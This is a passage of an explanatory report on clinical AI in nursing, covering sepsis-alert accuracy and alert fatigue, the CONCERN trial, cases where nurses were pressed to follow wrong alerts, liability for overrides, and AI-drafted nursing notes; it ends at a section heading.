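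*Deciding with the machine*, Limongi's (2026) editorial about nursing in Latin America, describes two scenes that match these habits. In one, a night nurse dismisses sepsis alerts by reflex after weeks of false ones. In the other, a novice delays reporting a patient's subtle decline because the system has flagged nothing. Limongi argues that the weak point in both is the fit between the system's design and the limits of human attention, not the model's predictive power. The arithmetic only partly supports this, because if the invented tool kept its 80% sensitivity but had 98% specificity, its false alerts would fall from 95 to 19 and nurses would have much less reason to ignore it.

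### Epic's sepsis model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) recounts that outside evaluations, including one published in 2021, found that the model performed poorly. One possible reason is that it used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert that follows the order adds little.

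Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, said of Epic's alert system, "I've sent people to ICU and that thing never went off," according to Becker's Hospital Review's *‘I don’t ever trust Epic to be correct’*. Epic replied that hospitals using an updated version had seen more timely alerts and fewer false positives.

Epic released that second version in 2022. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. They set the threshold in each system so that the model flagged 60% of sepsis cases. Between 13% and 26% of flagged patients then developed sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version. The new version therefore produced about 3 to 7 false alerts for every true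 one, down from 6 to 13.

The newest evaluations found similar proportions. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the model at Mass General Brigham without showing clinicians the scores. Tuttle and colleagues did the same at three Tufts Medicine hospitals, using the version Epic supplies before any tuning to local patients.

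| Evaluation of version 2 | Alert threshold | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, four systems | 14 to 37 | 60%, fixed by the researchers | 13 to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues, Mass General Brigham | 9 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues, Tufts Medicine | 25 | 62% | 14.5% |

In the Mass General Brigham result, a real counterpart to the invented example, about 29 of every 1,000 encounters involved sepsis. The model flagged 24 of these and missed 5, but it also flagged about 187 patients who did not develop sepsis.

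The alert thresholds in the table differ between hospitals, so a nurse who changes jobs may have to relearn what counts as a high score. In the study of four systems, a score of 30 would have set off an alert in Michigan, where the threshold was 14, but not at Emory in Georgia, where it was 37.

Counting each patient once may also understate the burden of alerts on a shift, because one patient can set off many. At Tufts, researchers found 6 false alerts for every true one when they counted patients, but 24 when they assessed each prediction separately. Wong and colleagues similarly found that staff would have to handle between 21 and 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis beginning within the next 12 hours.

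Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts nurses receive by muting further alerts for a patient after the first, but they may miss more patients with sepsis as a result. Wong and colleagues recommend muting because they found that an eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts, although most of the remaining ones were still false. In the Tufts simulation, however, muting lowered the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53. The AUROC is the probability that a case with the outcome scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Tuttle and colleagues suggest that early false alerts suppressed later, correct ones in patients who went on to develop sepsis. Tuning the model to local patients might have produced a better result. The four systems that did so reported higher AUROCs before muting, from 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour horizon.

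The model helps ward nurses less than emergency department nurses. At Mass General Brigham, its AUROC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Infections that begin in hospital, such as those that follow bowel surgery, are harder to predict than those patients arrive with.

Some of the measured accuracy may also reflect what staff already suspect. Dutta and colleagues repeated their analysis using only scores from before anyone had ordered a lactate test, a blood test that clinicians often order when they are concerned about sepsis. The AUROC for the whole encounter fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop when they compared the model with clinicians' first orders for antibiotics, lactate or cultures. Where the model was right, it preceded those orders by a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours,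 depending on the health system, which is enough time to help a patient if someone responds.

A live alert can seem more accurate than it is, because staff may respond to it by taking cultures and starting antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis that the researchers used. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but sepsis rates did not change after the new version went live, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version. The study did not measure whether patients did better. Epic says studies in clinical settings have found improved outcomes, according to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*.

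All these figures measure how often nurses would get a false alert, not how often they ignore a true one, so alert fatigue with this model remains a reasonable inference.

### What nurses and hospitals each see

In November 2023, BioIntelliSense (2023) and UC Davis Health announced a "transformational" programme for bone marrow transplant and cancer patients. Patients wore the company's BioButton, a small sensor on the chest that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing. Beebe, who is also a union representative, told Scientific American that its alerts often led nowhere and were vague, indicating that vital signs had changed without giving specifics. Nurses also asked how the device would work on different body types and how fast they had to respond, and Beebe says managers had few clear answers.

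The managers told nurses that the device could help detect bleeding in the brain, a particular risk for these patients. Beebe objected that the early signs of such a stroke are difficulty waking the patient, slurred speech or poor balance, which the BioButton does not measure. By the time a stroke changes the heart rate or breathing, she said, the patient may be close to death.

Beebe says UC Davis stopped using the BioButton after about a year because nurses were much faster at catching the sickest patients. The hospital says it tested the device alongside existing monitors and decided not to adopt it because its alerts offered no clear advantage over current monitoring. These accounts are compatible, though only Beebe specifically credits the nurses. Neither gives figures showing whether nurses or the device noticed problems first.

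The hospital had been less receptive to an earlier complaint. Becker's Hospital Review's *Why nurses are protesting AI* reports that a spokesperson accused Beebe of "fear-mongering" when she criticised false alarms from a tool that monitors vital signs. The tool may have been a different one, since the spokesperson said it had been in place since May 2022.

Managers at Houston Methodist viewed the BioButton more favourably. Sarah Pletcher, a vice president there, told Fortune (2024) that the device lets nurses take routine vital signs every eight hours instead of every four and reduces their stress. The two hospitals' views may not conflict, because UC Davis judged whether the device's alerts improved on existing monitoring, while Pletcher was describing the time it saves.

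Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse who also serves on the rapid response team at Kaiser Permanente's hospital in Modesto, California, estimates that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. Mitchell told Scientific American that hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert, which takes nurses away from patients they already know are at high risk. Kaiser replied that its monitoring tools support clinicians, that care teams make the decisions, and that it rigorously tests and continuously monitors the systems. The reply, as reported, does not include a false-alert rate.

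Scientific American does not name the tool, but the one it describes resembles the Advance Alert Monitor. Kaiser Permanente says the monitor's alerts go to rapid response nurses, who then assess the patient at the bedside. The company also says the monitor saves about 500 lives a year, according to a 2024 KQED report.

One nurse's estimate is weak evidence of a hospital's false-alert rate. But if Mitchell is right, half of the alerts are correct. A developer could be proud of that figure, even though Mitchell complains about it, because it is much higher than any evaluation of Epic's model found. Those evaluations covered only sepsis, however.

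If each check takes ten minutes, nurses would spend almost 16 hours on the 95 false alerts in the invented example. A false alert can also harm a patient directly when a protocol calls for treatment in response. This nearly happened to a dialysis patient in Nevada whom a sepsis alert marked for intravenous fluids.

The benefits are harder to see from the bedside, because when an alert leads to early treatment and the patient never gets worse, the result looks much like a false alarm. Kelly Gleason, a nurse researcher at Johns Hopkins, asks of such cases in UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, "was that rescue ever going to be needed?" Hospital managers can compare death rates across thousands of patients, where a real benefit should appear, but those totals don't show which patients' call bells went unanswered while a nurse checked on someone who was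 fine.

### Nurses and a model predict the same patients

In September and October 2024, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York asked triage nurses (who assess patients on arrival) at six emergency departments to predict, yes or no, whether the hospital would admit each patient. *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compares predictions from 574 nurses, covering 46,912 visits, with a model's predictions for the same patients. The model was trained on data from a set of 1.8 million visits.

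The model was right 85.4% of the time and the nurses 81.6%. As with deterioration, accuracy alone is a weak measure here. The reported figures imply that the hospitals admitted about 20% of these patients, so predicting that nobody would be admitted would have been right about 80% of the time. The model also did better on more useful measures. It identified 71% of the patients who were admitted, compared with 65% for the nurses. Of the admissions it predicted, 61% were correct, compared with 52% for the nurses.

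Adding the nurses' answers did not improve accuracy. The combination was 86.2% accurate, while the model alone reached 86.7% at the threshold the researchers used for this test.

This is good evidence that software can forecast demand for beds better than triage nurses can, but much weaker evidence that nurses' observations add nothing. The model already used the nurses' triage notes and the urgency score they gave each patient, which was one of its strongest single predictors. The combined prediction therefore counted some of the nurses' judgment twice, and it did not improve on the model's own prediction.

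The researchers also combined the predictions by a simple vote, which gives a guess the same weight as a confident prediction. Nover and colleagues cite an earlier study in which nurses did worse than a scoring tool overall but better when they were confident that a patient needed admission. That study suggested letting nurses overrule the tool when they felt certain. The Mount Sinai nurses had no way to record how sure they were.

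Admission is also a different outcome from deterioration. Admission depends partly on age and medical history, which a computer can search quickly. The first signs that a patient on a ward is deteriorating may not be in the chart. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at Berkeley, told Scientific American that models lack information such as how patients answer questions and how they walk.

### What nurses' worry predicts

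Many hospitals already let a nurse call the rapid response team out of worry alone. In *When Nurses Worry*, Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025) note that nurses use this criterion when other clinical signs do not show deterioration.

In *The fifth vital sign?* (2019), Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues tested how well that worry predicts deterioration at the Mayo Clinic. Nurses on two medical and two surgical units scored their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of the shift and again whenever it changed. They scored 3,185 patients over 31,159 patient-shifts and identified 492 possible deteriorations. Three reviewers who did not know the scores examined each case, and a majority confirmed 380, or 77%. Nurses with less than a year of experience were right 68% of the time, compared with 79% for the rest.

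The usual risk of transfer to intensive care was 0.15% per patient-day. It rose to 2.6% after a worry score of 3 or 4 and to 5.8% after a 4. If only transfers counted, even the highest score would usually be a false alarm. The reviewers confirmed far more cases because they also counted patients who got worse and recovered on the ward. Part of the gap between nurses' hit rate and the software's may come from how researchers define a correct warning.

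The Mayo study does not prove that worry adds information beyond vital signs. The nurses knew the vital signs when they gave their scores, and the researchers did not test a vital-sign score on the same patients. A worried nurse also calls for help, which can lead to a transfer. A Dutch study that Romero-Brufau and colleagues cite offers more direct evidence. In that study, a structured score of nurses' worry improved on calling criteria that used vital signs, though the score included specific signs as well as general worry.

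Nurses' judgment also has gaps. The fieldwork study *How nurses use National Early Warning Score and Individual Early Warning Score* cites earlier research that found neither clinical judgment nor early-warning scores sufficient alone.

A nurse's worry helps a patient only if someone acts on it. When a Mayo nurse's worry score rose to 4 during a shift, the nurse called a doctor or other provider in 98% of cases, but the provider came to the bedside in only 43%. Some problems can be solved by phone, but a nurse can also notice and report deterioration without any provider coming to see the patient.

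### The CONCERN trial

CONCERN is an early-warning tool that makes nurses' worry visible to everyone on the team. Worried nurses take vital signs more often or at unusual hours, such as the middle of the night. They also give more as-needed medicines and write more comments. Other staff rarely look at those comments, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* (2021), an earlier paper on the tool. CONCERN's model looks for these patterns and shows a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name, updating it every hour. The icon does not interrupt work or need to be dismissed.

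*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that ran for one year at each of two US health systems. *Nature Medicine* published the final paper in April 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units to show the icon or continue with usual care, and analysed 60,893 hospital stays. They counted 181 deaths among 33,024 stays with the icon and 265 among 27,869 without it. After adjustment, the risk of death at any given time was 35.6% lower with the icon. By NEJM Journal Watch's calculation, the death rate was 0.55% with the icon and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients.

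Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by about 25%, which Rossetti and colleagues interpret as staff recognising patients early enough to help them. The risk of sepsis fell by 7.5%, while cardiac arrests and readmissions did not differ significantly. The 2024 paper also reports an 11.2% shorter stay, but its ratio of 0.914 and its average stays of 157.9 and 172.7 hours both imply a reduction of 8.6%.

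The main analysis followed each patient only to the first bad event, so a death after an unplanned transfer did not count as a death. If the icon led staff to move dying patients to intensive care sooner, it could have lowered the death count without saving them. But that cannot explain the whole difference. At the usual-care rates, the icon group would have had about 314 counted deaths and 447 unplanned transfers. It had 133 fewer deaths and 58 more transfers, so even if all 58 additional patients had died, most of the gap in deaths would remain.

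This is much stronger evidence of benefit than any accuracy figure, because the researchers randomised the units and measured what happened to patients. However, the developers ran the trial, and *Nurse-Driven, Human-Centered AI* (Rossetti, 2026) discloses that the lead researcher is a named inventor on a related patent application. The trial also compared the icon with usual care, not with a rival tool that reads vital signs. It supports using nurses' concern as a signal, but it does not show that this signal is better than every alternative.

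### When nurses' observations feed the tool

CONCERN depends on nurses continuing to act on their own worry. Suppose the nurse caring for the man recovering from bowel surgery decides against taking an extra set of vital signs because the icon is green. This omission error leaves less evidence of concern in the chart, so the next score is more likely to be green, which may reassure the doctor and the nurse on the following shift.

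A yellow icon could have the opposite effect. It may lead a nurse to check the patient more often, and the model may count those checks as further signs of concern. In *Doctors Are from Mars, Nurses Are from Venus*, AgileMD, which sells an early-warning tool called eCART, describes a similar sequence as an advantage. A rising score prompts the nurse to reassess the patient and record a level of worry, which the doctor then sees alongside the score. The reassessment may reveal something new, but a doctor who treats the score and the worry as independent warnings could be counting some of the same evidence twice.

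Other tools could also lose information if nurses observed less. Epic's model uses nursing assessments, and Mount Sinai's uses triage notes. When Houston Methodist's nurses take routine vital signs every eight hours instead of every four, they lose three of six daily occasions to look closely at the patient, unless they use the time saved to visit for other reasons. The sensor still records heart rate, but it cannot record changes such as a talkative patient going quiet.

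Charting can also change for reasons other than deference to a tool. Gleason points out that nurses on a hectic shift may take vital signs on time but enter them late, and that charting habits vary even within a unit. CONCERN could then receive its signal late on the shifts when patients most need attention. More hopefully, Gleason suggests that the tool may encourage nurses to show their worry through charting.

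The major studies of these tools do not show whether deference weakens nurses' observations. Nover and colleagues say they did not track how their study might have changed clinical behaviour. The evaluations at Mass General Brigham and Tufts could not have detected such an effect, because clinicians never saw the scores. The main text of the 2024 CONCERN paper does not report whether nurses charted differently once they could see the icon. The lower death rate suggests that any loss of information did not cancel the benefit within a year, but habits may take longer to change.

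Researchers could use the CONCERN trial to test whether a green icon leads nurses to check patients less often. They could calculate scores for the usual-care units, whose nurses never saw them, and find patients who would have had a green icon. They could then compare how often nurses took unscheduled vital signs from those patients and from similar patients whose nurses saw a green icon. Fewer checks in the second group would suggest that the icon was discouraging the observations it depends on, and a review of those patients' charts could show whether the missing checks mattered.

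## Who decides and who answers when a nurse disagrees with the AI

Hospital rules can require a nurse to follow an alert she believes is wrong. Melissa Beebe, the UC Davis oncology nurse who found the BioButton's alerts vague, was sure that a sepsis alert for one of her patients was wrong. The patient had leukaemia, which can alter the blood counts used to detect infection, and she thought the algorithm had ignored it. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, which summarises a June 2023 Wall Street Journal article, reports that hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol after such an alert unless a physician approved an override. According to the Journal, Beebe drew the patient's blood as the protocol required.

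Beebe had weighed the evidence and reached her own conclusion, but the rule made that conclusion irrelevant. Her case therefore does not fit the definition of automation bias, although on the chart it looks the same as that of a nurse who accepted the alert without thinking. A hospital that confuses the two might send Beebe on a course about checking the evidence, which she had already done, instead of giving her the authority she needed to act on her judgment.

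### A sepsis flag in Nevada

Adam Hart, who was caring for the dialysis patient in Nevada, refused to comply. Scientific American describes the episode in enough detail for readers to ask what could have stopped the error at each step.

1. Hart was helping in the emergency department at St. Rose Dominican Hospital. An ambulance crew was reporting on an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure when the hospital's system flagged sepsis. A note about kidney failure beside the flag would have helped, but only if her record already contained the diagnosis, and she had just arrived.
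2. The flag set off a protocol that called for intravenous fluid. Sepsis protocols commonly use 30 millilitres per kilogram of body weight, or about two litres for a woman of 70 kilograms, and a patient whose kidneys have failed may be unable to pass the excess as urine. An exception for dialysis patients could have prevented the error here without requiring anyone to disobey.
3. The charge nurse, who runs the shift, told Hart to take the woman to a room, measure her vital signs and start the fluid. The instruction could have made the fluid depend on what he found.
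4. Hart examined her, saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone and warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. This safeguard worked because he looked at the patient before starting the drip.
5. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert. The hospital could have had a rule that a nurse's specific safety objection pauses the protocol until a doctor sees the patient.
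6. Hart refused. A physician overheard the argument, stepped in and ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding much fluid. Hart's refusal kept the fluid out, but the woman still needed treatment, and she got it because a doctor happened to be within earshot. A set procedure for calling one would have left less to luck.

A hospital spokesperson would not comment on the case but said the hospital sees AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgment. In Hart's account, the alert did supersede his judgment until the physician arrived. The comment does not make clear whether the protocol allowed a nurse to withhold the fluid.

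The story relies on Hart's word, and published versions differ. The Associated Press account, in IBJ's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, says the physician's intervention led to a slow infusion of fluids and doesn't mention dopamine. Both versions may be true, since hospitals give dopamine as a slow drip. An entry listed on the AI Incident Database's *Nurses* page says the alert "reportedly" prompted the episode. The entry is dated 17 February 2026, when Scientific American published its article, but the events took place a few years earlier.

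It is unclear from these accounts whether the woman had sepsis, so the flag may have been right. The danger came from the treatment the hospital had attached to the flag, so a more accurate model might have led to the same instruction.

### The pressure to comply

A risk score is an estimate, but a protocol can turn it into an order. A nurse who doubts the score then also has to challenge the people who enforce the protocol. Beebe needed a physician's approval, and Hart had to defy the person running his shift. The software may have some of the same authority even when no superior is in the room. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, suggest that overruling an AI system may feel to a junior doctor like overruling a senior colleague on the telephone.

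Objecting also takes time. A nurse who complies follows familiar steps, but one who objects has to find a doctor, explain the problem and write down the reason while other patients wait.

Record-keeping also gives nurses an incentive to follow the AI. Suppose a nurse believes 100 sepsis alerts are false, and she is right about 95 of them. If she overrides them all, 95 patients avoid unnecessary tests or treatment, but five charts show that she dismissed a correct warning. If she follows them all, five patients get early treatment and 95 get unnecessary care, which few people will investigate. Which policy is better for patients depends on how harmful the treatment is compared with a delay, but following the alerts is safer for the nurse's record either way.

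Employers can add to this pressure by scoring nurses. Pa Vue, a Kaiser Permanente call-centre nurse and union representative, said she had seen nurses get lower performance scores for following their professional opinion over software recommendations, according to The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026). Vue also recalled losing points for repeating advice to a patient with unusual symptoms and a possible heart problem. In 2024, Kaiser spent several months testing AI that rated the empathy and tone of nurses' voices.

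Kaiser said that it does not use average call time to assess performance and that people review and oversee its call-centre tools. It declined to answer questions about the tone tool. The Markup spoke to seven current and former nurses as their union was starting contract talks in which AI was a likely issue. Their accounts show how scoring could discourage overrides, but not how often it does. The nurses also could not say whether patients were harmed, because their contact with patients ends with the call.

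### What surveys can and cannot show

The most quoted figures on overrides come from a survey that National Nurses United, the largest US union of registered nurses, ran between January and March 2024. More than 2,300 members responded. Half said their employer used algorithms to estimate acuity (how ill a patient is) and to predict how many hours of nursing the patient would need. Of that half, 69% said the result did not match their own assessment.

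Some nurses in the survey also said they could not change what the software produced. Where hospitals used scores to predict outcomes, complications or progress towards discharge, 40% of nurses said they could not modify the scores to reflect their judgment. Where devices used images and sound to produce pain scores or wound assessments, 29% said they could not change the results.

Others have since inflated these numbers. The Markup applied the 69% disagreement figure to all the nurses surveyed, but that figure covers only half the sample, so the share of the whole is about 35%. A column in American Nurse claims that most of the nurses who disagree with the algorithm cannot override it, but the union reported 40% and 29%, and those figures were for different groups of nurses.

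The union was campaigning for a pause on AI in health care when it published the survey, and members with complaints may have been more likely to respond. A mismatch between a nurse's assessment and the software's does not show which was right. The question about modifying scores also does not cover whether nurses must act on them. A nurse who cannot change a sepsis score may still be free to withhold the fluid, but a wrong acuity score can cause harm even if no nurse acts on it. Cathy Kennedy, a vice president of the union, says that these scores often underrate patients' needs, which leaves units short of nurses. The nurses then chart late, and the software works from incomplete data.

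In September 2026, *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* (Diaz, 2026) reported a survey in which 65% of hospital nursing professionals described behavioural tracking. This measures how many notice being watched. Some of them may work as before, and the percentage does not show whether the others follow more wrong alerts.

### Feeling safe to question the software

Psychological safety is the belief that one can take a risk in front of colleagues, such as admitting a mistake, without being punished or humiliated. Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to AI in *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention*, asking whether nurses felt able to use, question, override or report concerns about an AI system without fear of blame.

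The researchers invited all 196 eligible triage nurses at nine hospitals in Shanghai and analysed 162 questionnaires from the summer of 2025. Each nurse had used the same system for at least three months. The system used vital signs and the patient's main complaint to recommend one of four levels of urgency, but the nurse made the final decision.

Nurses who felt psychologically safer had a more favourable attitude to the system. Among nurses who rated the system's explanations and its fit with their work equally, those one standard deviation higher on psychological safety were 0.40 standard deviations higher on attitude. Fit with the work had a somewhat stronger association with attitude, at 0.48, and explanations had a similar one, at 0.39. Nurses with a more favourable attitude also had a stronger intention to keep using the system. That link appeared weaker among nurses who worried more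 about errors, unclear law and professional liability, but the effect was small and its confidence interval included zero.

Psychological safety and worry about risk were almost unrelated. A nurse could trust colleagues not to blame her and still fear a lawsuit. This fits Jiang and colleagues' advice that hospitals should define who is responsible for what, instead of relying on informal reassurance.

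The study can't show that a safer climate causes nurses to like the system, because everyone answered all the questions at one time. Perhaps nurses who like the system also feel more comfortable at work. The researchers also didn't measure whether nurses rejected wrong recommendations, so nurses who like the system could even be relying on it too much. To find out whether psychological safety protects patients, researchers would have to compare what nurses on different wards do when the recommended level is wrong.

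### Who holds the nurse responsible

The profession's ethical guidance is clear that nurses remain responsible when they use AI. The American Nurses Association's *The Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice* (2022) treats AI as an addition to a nurse's knowledge and skill. Quoting the association's 2015 code of ethics, it holds nurses accountable for their practice "even in instances of system or technology failure". The association has since replaced that code, but a 12-member expert panel that compared AI with the 2025 version still concluded that nurses must actively oversee the technology, according to the University of Minnesota's *AI needs a nurse*.

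The 2022 statement is an ethical position with no legal force of its own, although South Carolina's licensing agency hosts a copy on its website. The state licensing board, the employer and, if a patient sues, a court could each judge a nurse's decision by different standards. A board can discipline a nurse even when no patient was harmed, and it can suspend or revoke the licence. An employer can dismiss a nurse for breaking a policy. In a negligence case, the patient must prove that the nurse fell short of reasonable care and that this caused an injury.

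The table applies these general principles to two invented endings of the Hart case. Actual results would vary with state law, hospital policy and the facts.

| Who judges | The nurse gives the fluid and it floods the patient's lungs | The nurse withholds the fluid and the patient dies of sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing board | Asks why the nurse carried out an instruction that the catheter made unsafe | Asks whether the nurse examined the patient, called a doctor and recorded the reasons |
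| Employer | May defend the nurse for following the protocol, or blame the nurse for not speaking up | May discipline the nurse for breaking the protocol, even if the decision was reasonable |
| Negligence court | Treats the protocol as evidence of accepted practice, but may still find that a careful nurse would have stopped | Treats the flag as evidence that the nurse had a warning, but requires proof that the fluid would probably have saved the patient |

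We found no published board decision or court judgment about a nurse who followed or overrode an AI tool. *Failure to refer patient to emergency room* (2022), in the Professional Negligence Law Reporter, describes the closest case, but does not mention software. Kenneth Flach's wife told an advice nurse on a Kaiser helpline that he was weak, wheezing and coughing up orange mucus. The nurse booked a telephone appointment with a doctor, who diagnosed an upper respiratory infection. The next day, Flach was in septic shock from pneumonia. He died, and in 2022 an arbitrator awarded his family almost $3 million.

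The family argued that the nurse should have contacted the on-call advice doctor or sent Flach to an emergency room, and that the doctor should have ordered an X-ray. They brought the claim against Kaiser organisations. Suing the employer is common in the United States, where employers are generally liable for negligence by employees in the course of their work. A nurse who fears financial ruin after one bad decision may therefore overestimate that risk, but could still lose their job or licence even if the employer pays.

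Nursing leaders worry about the risk to nurses' licences. According to a summary on the blog Awesome Capital (2026), the American Nurses Association's May 2026 report lists unclear accountability among leaders' main concerns and mentions a common fear of "licensure exposure". Black Book Research's *Nurses Week Report* (2026) surveyed 118 nurse managers and found that support for AI documentation depended partly on its not shifting legal or audit risk to bedside staff. Black Book is a market research firm, and managers' views may differ from those of the nurses they supervise.

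### Responsibility without control

Hospitals and professional bodies often describe the nurse or other clinician as the final decision-maker, for good reasons. Someone at the bedside can see things that the software cannot, such as a catheter under a collarbone, and a person who must answer for a decision has a reason to look. The principle also supports nurses' authority. If a nurse were not responsible for the decision to give fluid, a hospital could more easily argue that she had no right to refuse.

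The objection is that nurses can carry the responsibility without having the authority. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how people take the blame when automated systems fail, even if they had little control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447.

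The 2022 ethics statement shows how this could happen in nursing. It says nurses who integrate AI into their practice are responsible for ensuring its validity. Yet it also acknowledges that many health-record algorithms are trade secrets, which makes expectations of transparency "unrealistic", and that the average person might not understand them even if companies disclosed them. A bedside nurse cannot validate a sepsis model under those conditions. The statement calls for rules that hold developers "morally accountable", but it does not say how developers and nurses would share responsibility.

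Many nurses also have little say over which tools they use. In the Elsevier survey, 41% of nurses said decisions about AI rarely or never reflected their views, while only 19% of physicians thought nurses' views were left out, according to *Nurses feel left out of AI adoption* in Becker's ASC. Only 8% of nurses in Incredible Health's survey said their employer always included frontline staff in choosing AI tools. Wells and Park add that employers often expect nurses to work with untested tools without telling them who is responsible for an error.

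Holm and colleagues give an example of a clinician who does believe the tool. A junior doctor in a busy emergency department examines a patient with chest pain and consults an AI system, as the department's guideline requires. She has heard that the system is more accurate than the average cardiologist. It gives a 76% probability for a condition that fits the symptoms, and she starts the recommended treatment. The patient has a rarer condition that makes the treatment dangerous. The doctor made the decision, but her employer had directed her to trust the system and given her little time to doubt it. Holm and colleagues argue that clinicians in this position are usually not negligent, though they could be if they accepted obviously flawed advice.

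The principle is easier to defend if it covers only what the nurse could have noticed and done. Hart was responsible for examining the patient and raising the alarm about the catheter. He had no control over the protocol, so the hospital was responsible for the missing dialysis exception. Calling him the final decision-maker would also have been misleading, because he could refuse to give the fluid but needed a doctor to order something else.

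### Ways to share the burden

A protected right to override would prevent an employer from punishing a nurse who rejects a tool's output for a sound clinical reason. California lawmakers considered a bill along these lines in 2026. Such a right would partly correct the imbalance that makes following an alert the safer choice for the nurse. Some nurses would also override correct alerts. A hospital could reduce that risk by requiring the nurse to examine the patient, record a reason and call a doctor if treatment might be urgent.

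A right to override the AI would help Beebe and Hart more than it would help the participants in the Ohio State experiment, who did not reliably recognise wrong predictions. People who believe a wrong score have no reason to override it, so the right addresses forced compliance but does little to reduce automation bias.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that hospitals also evaluate "safe harbour" rules for nurses who follow a protocol in good faith when the AI turns out to be wrong. Such rules would be fairer to novices who could not have spotted the error. But protecting only nurses who followed the tool would make overriding it even riskier by comparison, so the same protection would have to cover reasoned decisions to override it.

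Another option is to make vendors and hospitals bear more of the liability. A vendor knows how it built the model, and a hospital chooses the alert threshold, writes the protocol and sets staffing levels. Either can prevent the same error across thousands of patients, while a nurse can prevent it only for the patient in front of her. But someone must still prove whose mistake caused the injury, which is difficult. If Beebe was right that the algorithm ignored leukaemia, the vendor would be an obvious defendant. In Hart's case, the flag may have been correct, so vendor liability might have achieved nothing, and a claim about the hospital's protocol would be more natural.

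The rule that a clinician makes the final decision further complicates such claims, because a vendor can argue that its software only gave advice. Holm and colleagues note that the patient may not know whether to sue the hospital as the clinician's employer, the hospital for running an unsafe system, or the developer. A complex model's internal workings can make it harder to determine who is responsible.

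They propose no-fault compensation instead, which pays injured patients without requiring them to prove that anyone was negligent. New Zealand has had a scheme covering personal injuries since 1974. From 1992, patients had to show medical error, but a reform in 2005 removed that requirement. They now have to show that the injury was not a necessary part or ordinary consequence of treatment, given their underlying health. Patients covered by the scheme cannot sue for damages. The scheme's staff collect the evidence, and general taxation and levies on workers fund the payments for treatment injuries.

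If the lungs of Hart's patient had filled with fluid, such a scheme could have compensated her without anyone having to decide whether the model, the protocol or the nurse was to blame. Staff might also report AI errors more openly if their reports could not become evidence in a lawsuit. The main objection is cost, which rose in New Zealand as more patients became eligible. Critics also argue that hospitals have less reason to prevent injuries without the threat of lawsuits, and the same could apply to software companies.

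No-fault compensation would remove only one of the three threats to nurses, the lawsuit, because patients would receive money without suing. An employer could still dismiss a nurse for overriding the AI, and a licensing board could still investigate.

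## Checking notes, summaries and patient calls produced by AI

When AI drafts a note, the nurse edits it and signs it as her own work. She starts with finished sentences and has to work out which are wrong and what is missing, whereas a nurse writing her own note starts with what she saw and chooses what to record. Leaving in a false sentence is a commission error. Failing to notice that the draft lacks a finding she would have recorded is close to an omission error, because nothing on the screen prompts her to look for it.

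### From conversation to signed note

Ambient documentation software listens to a conversation and turns it into entries in the patient's record. Doctors used it first, and it is now reaching ward nurses. In July 2026, Mount Sinai Medical Center became the first health system in Florida to launch Epic's version for inpatient nurses, called Chart with Art, according to *Mount Sinai Medical Center Extends Epic’s Ambient AI to Inpatient Nursing* (Pennic, 2026).

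The American Hospital Association describes how nurses tested such a tool in Rover, Epic's phone app. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, a study from England, defines the technical stages that turn speech into a note. Suppose the man recovering from bowel surgery has his daughter with him when the nurse comes in.

1. The nurse starts recording on her phone and talks with them. The microphone picks up only what people say. If she sees that his abdomen is swollen but doesn't mention it, the draft will leave it out.
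2. Software separates the speakers and converts speech to text. The daughter says his pain was "eight last night". If the software mistakes her voice for his, the note will misattribute her remark to the patient.
3. A language model selects the relevant parts and places them in the record, with a pain score going into the pain field. It might enter last night's 8 as the current score, which is outdated content. It might also invent something, such as a soft abdomen that nobody mentioned.
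4. The nurse reviews the entries in the app. She can correct the pain score from memory if she does this straight away, but less reliably after seeing five more patients.
5. She files the entries to the chart. Her colleagues will now read them as her observations, and so will any early-warning tool that uses nursing assessments, as Epic's sepsis model does.

The draft would include the swollen abdomen only if the nurse described it aloud in front of the patient and his daughter, or typed it in afterwards. Some charting therefore shifts to the conversation, where a nurse may have good reasons not to say everything she thinks.

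### Errors in a fluent draft

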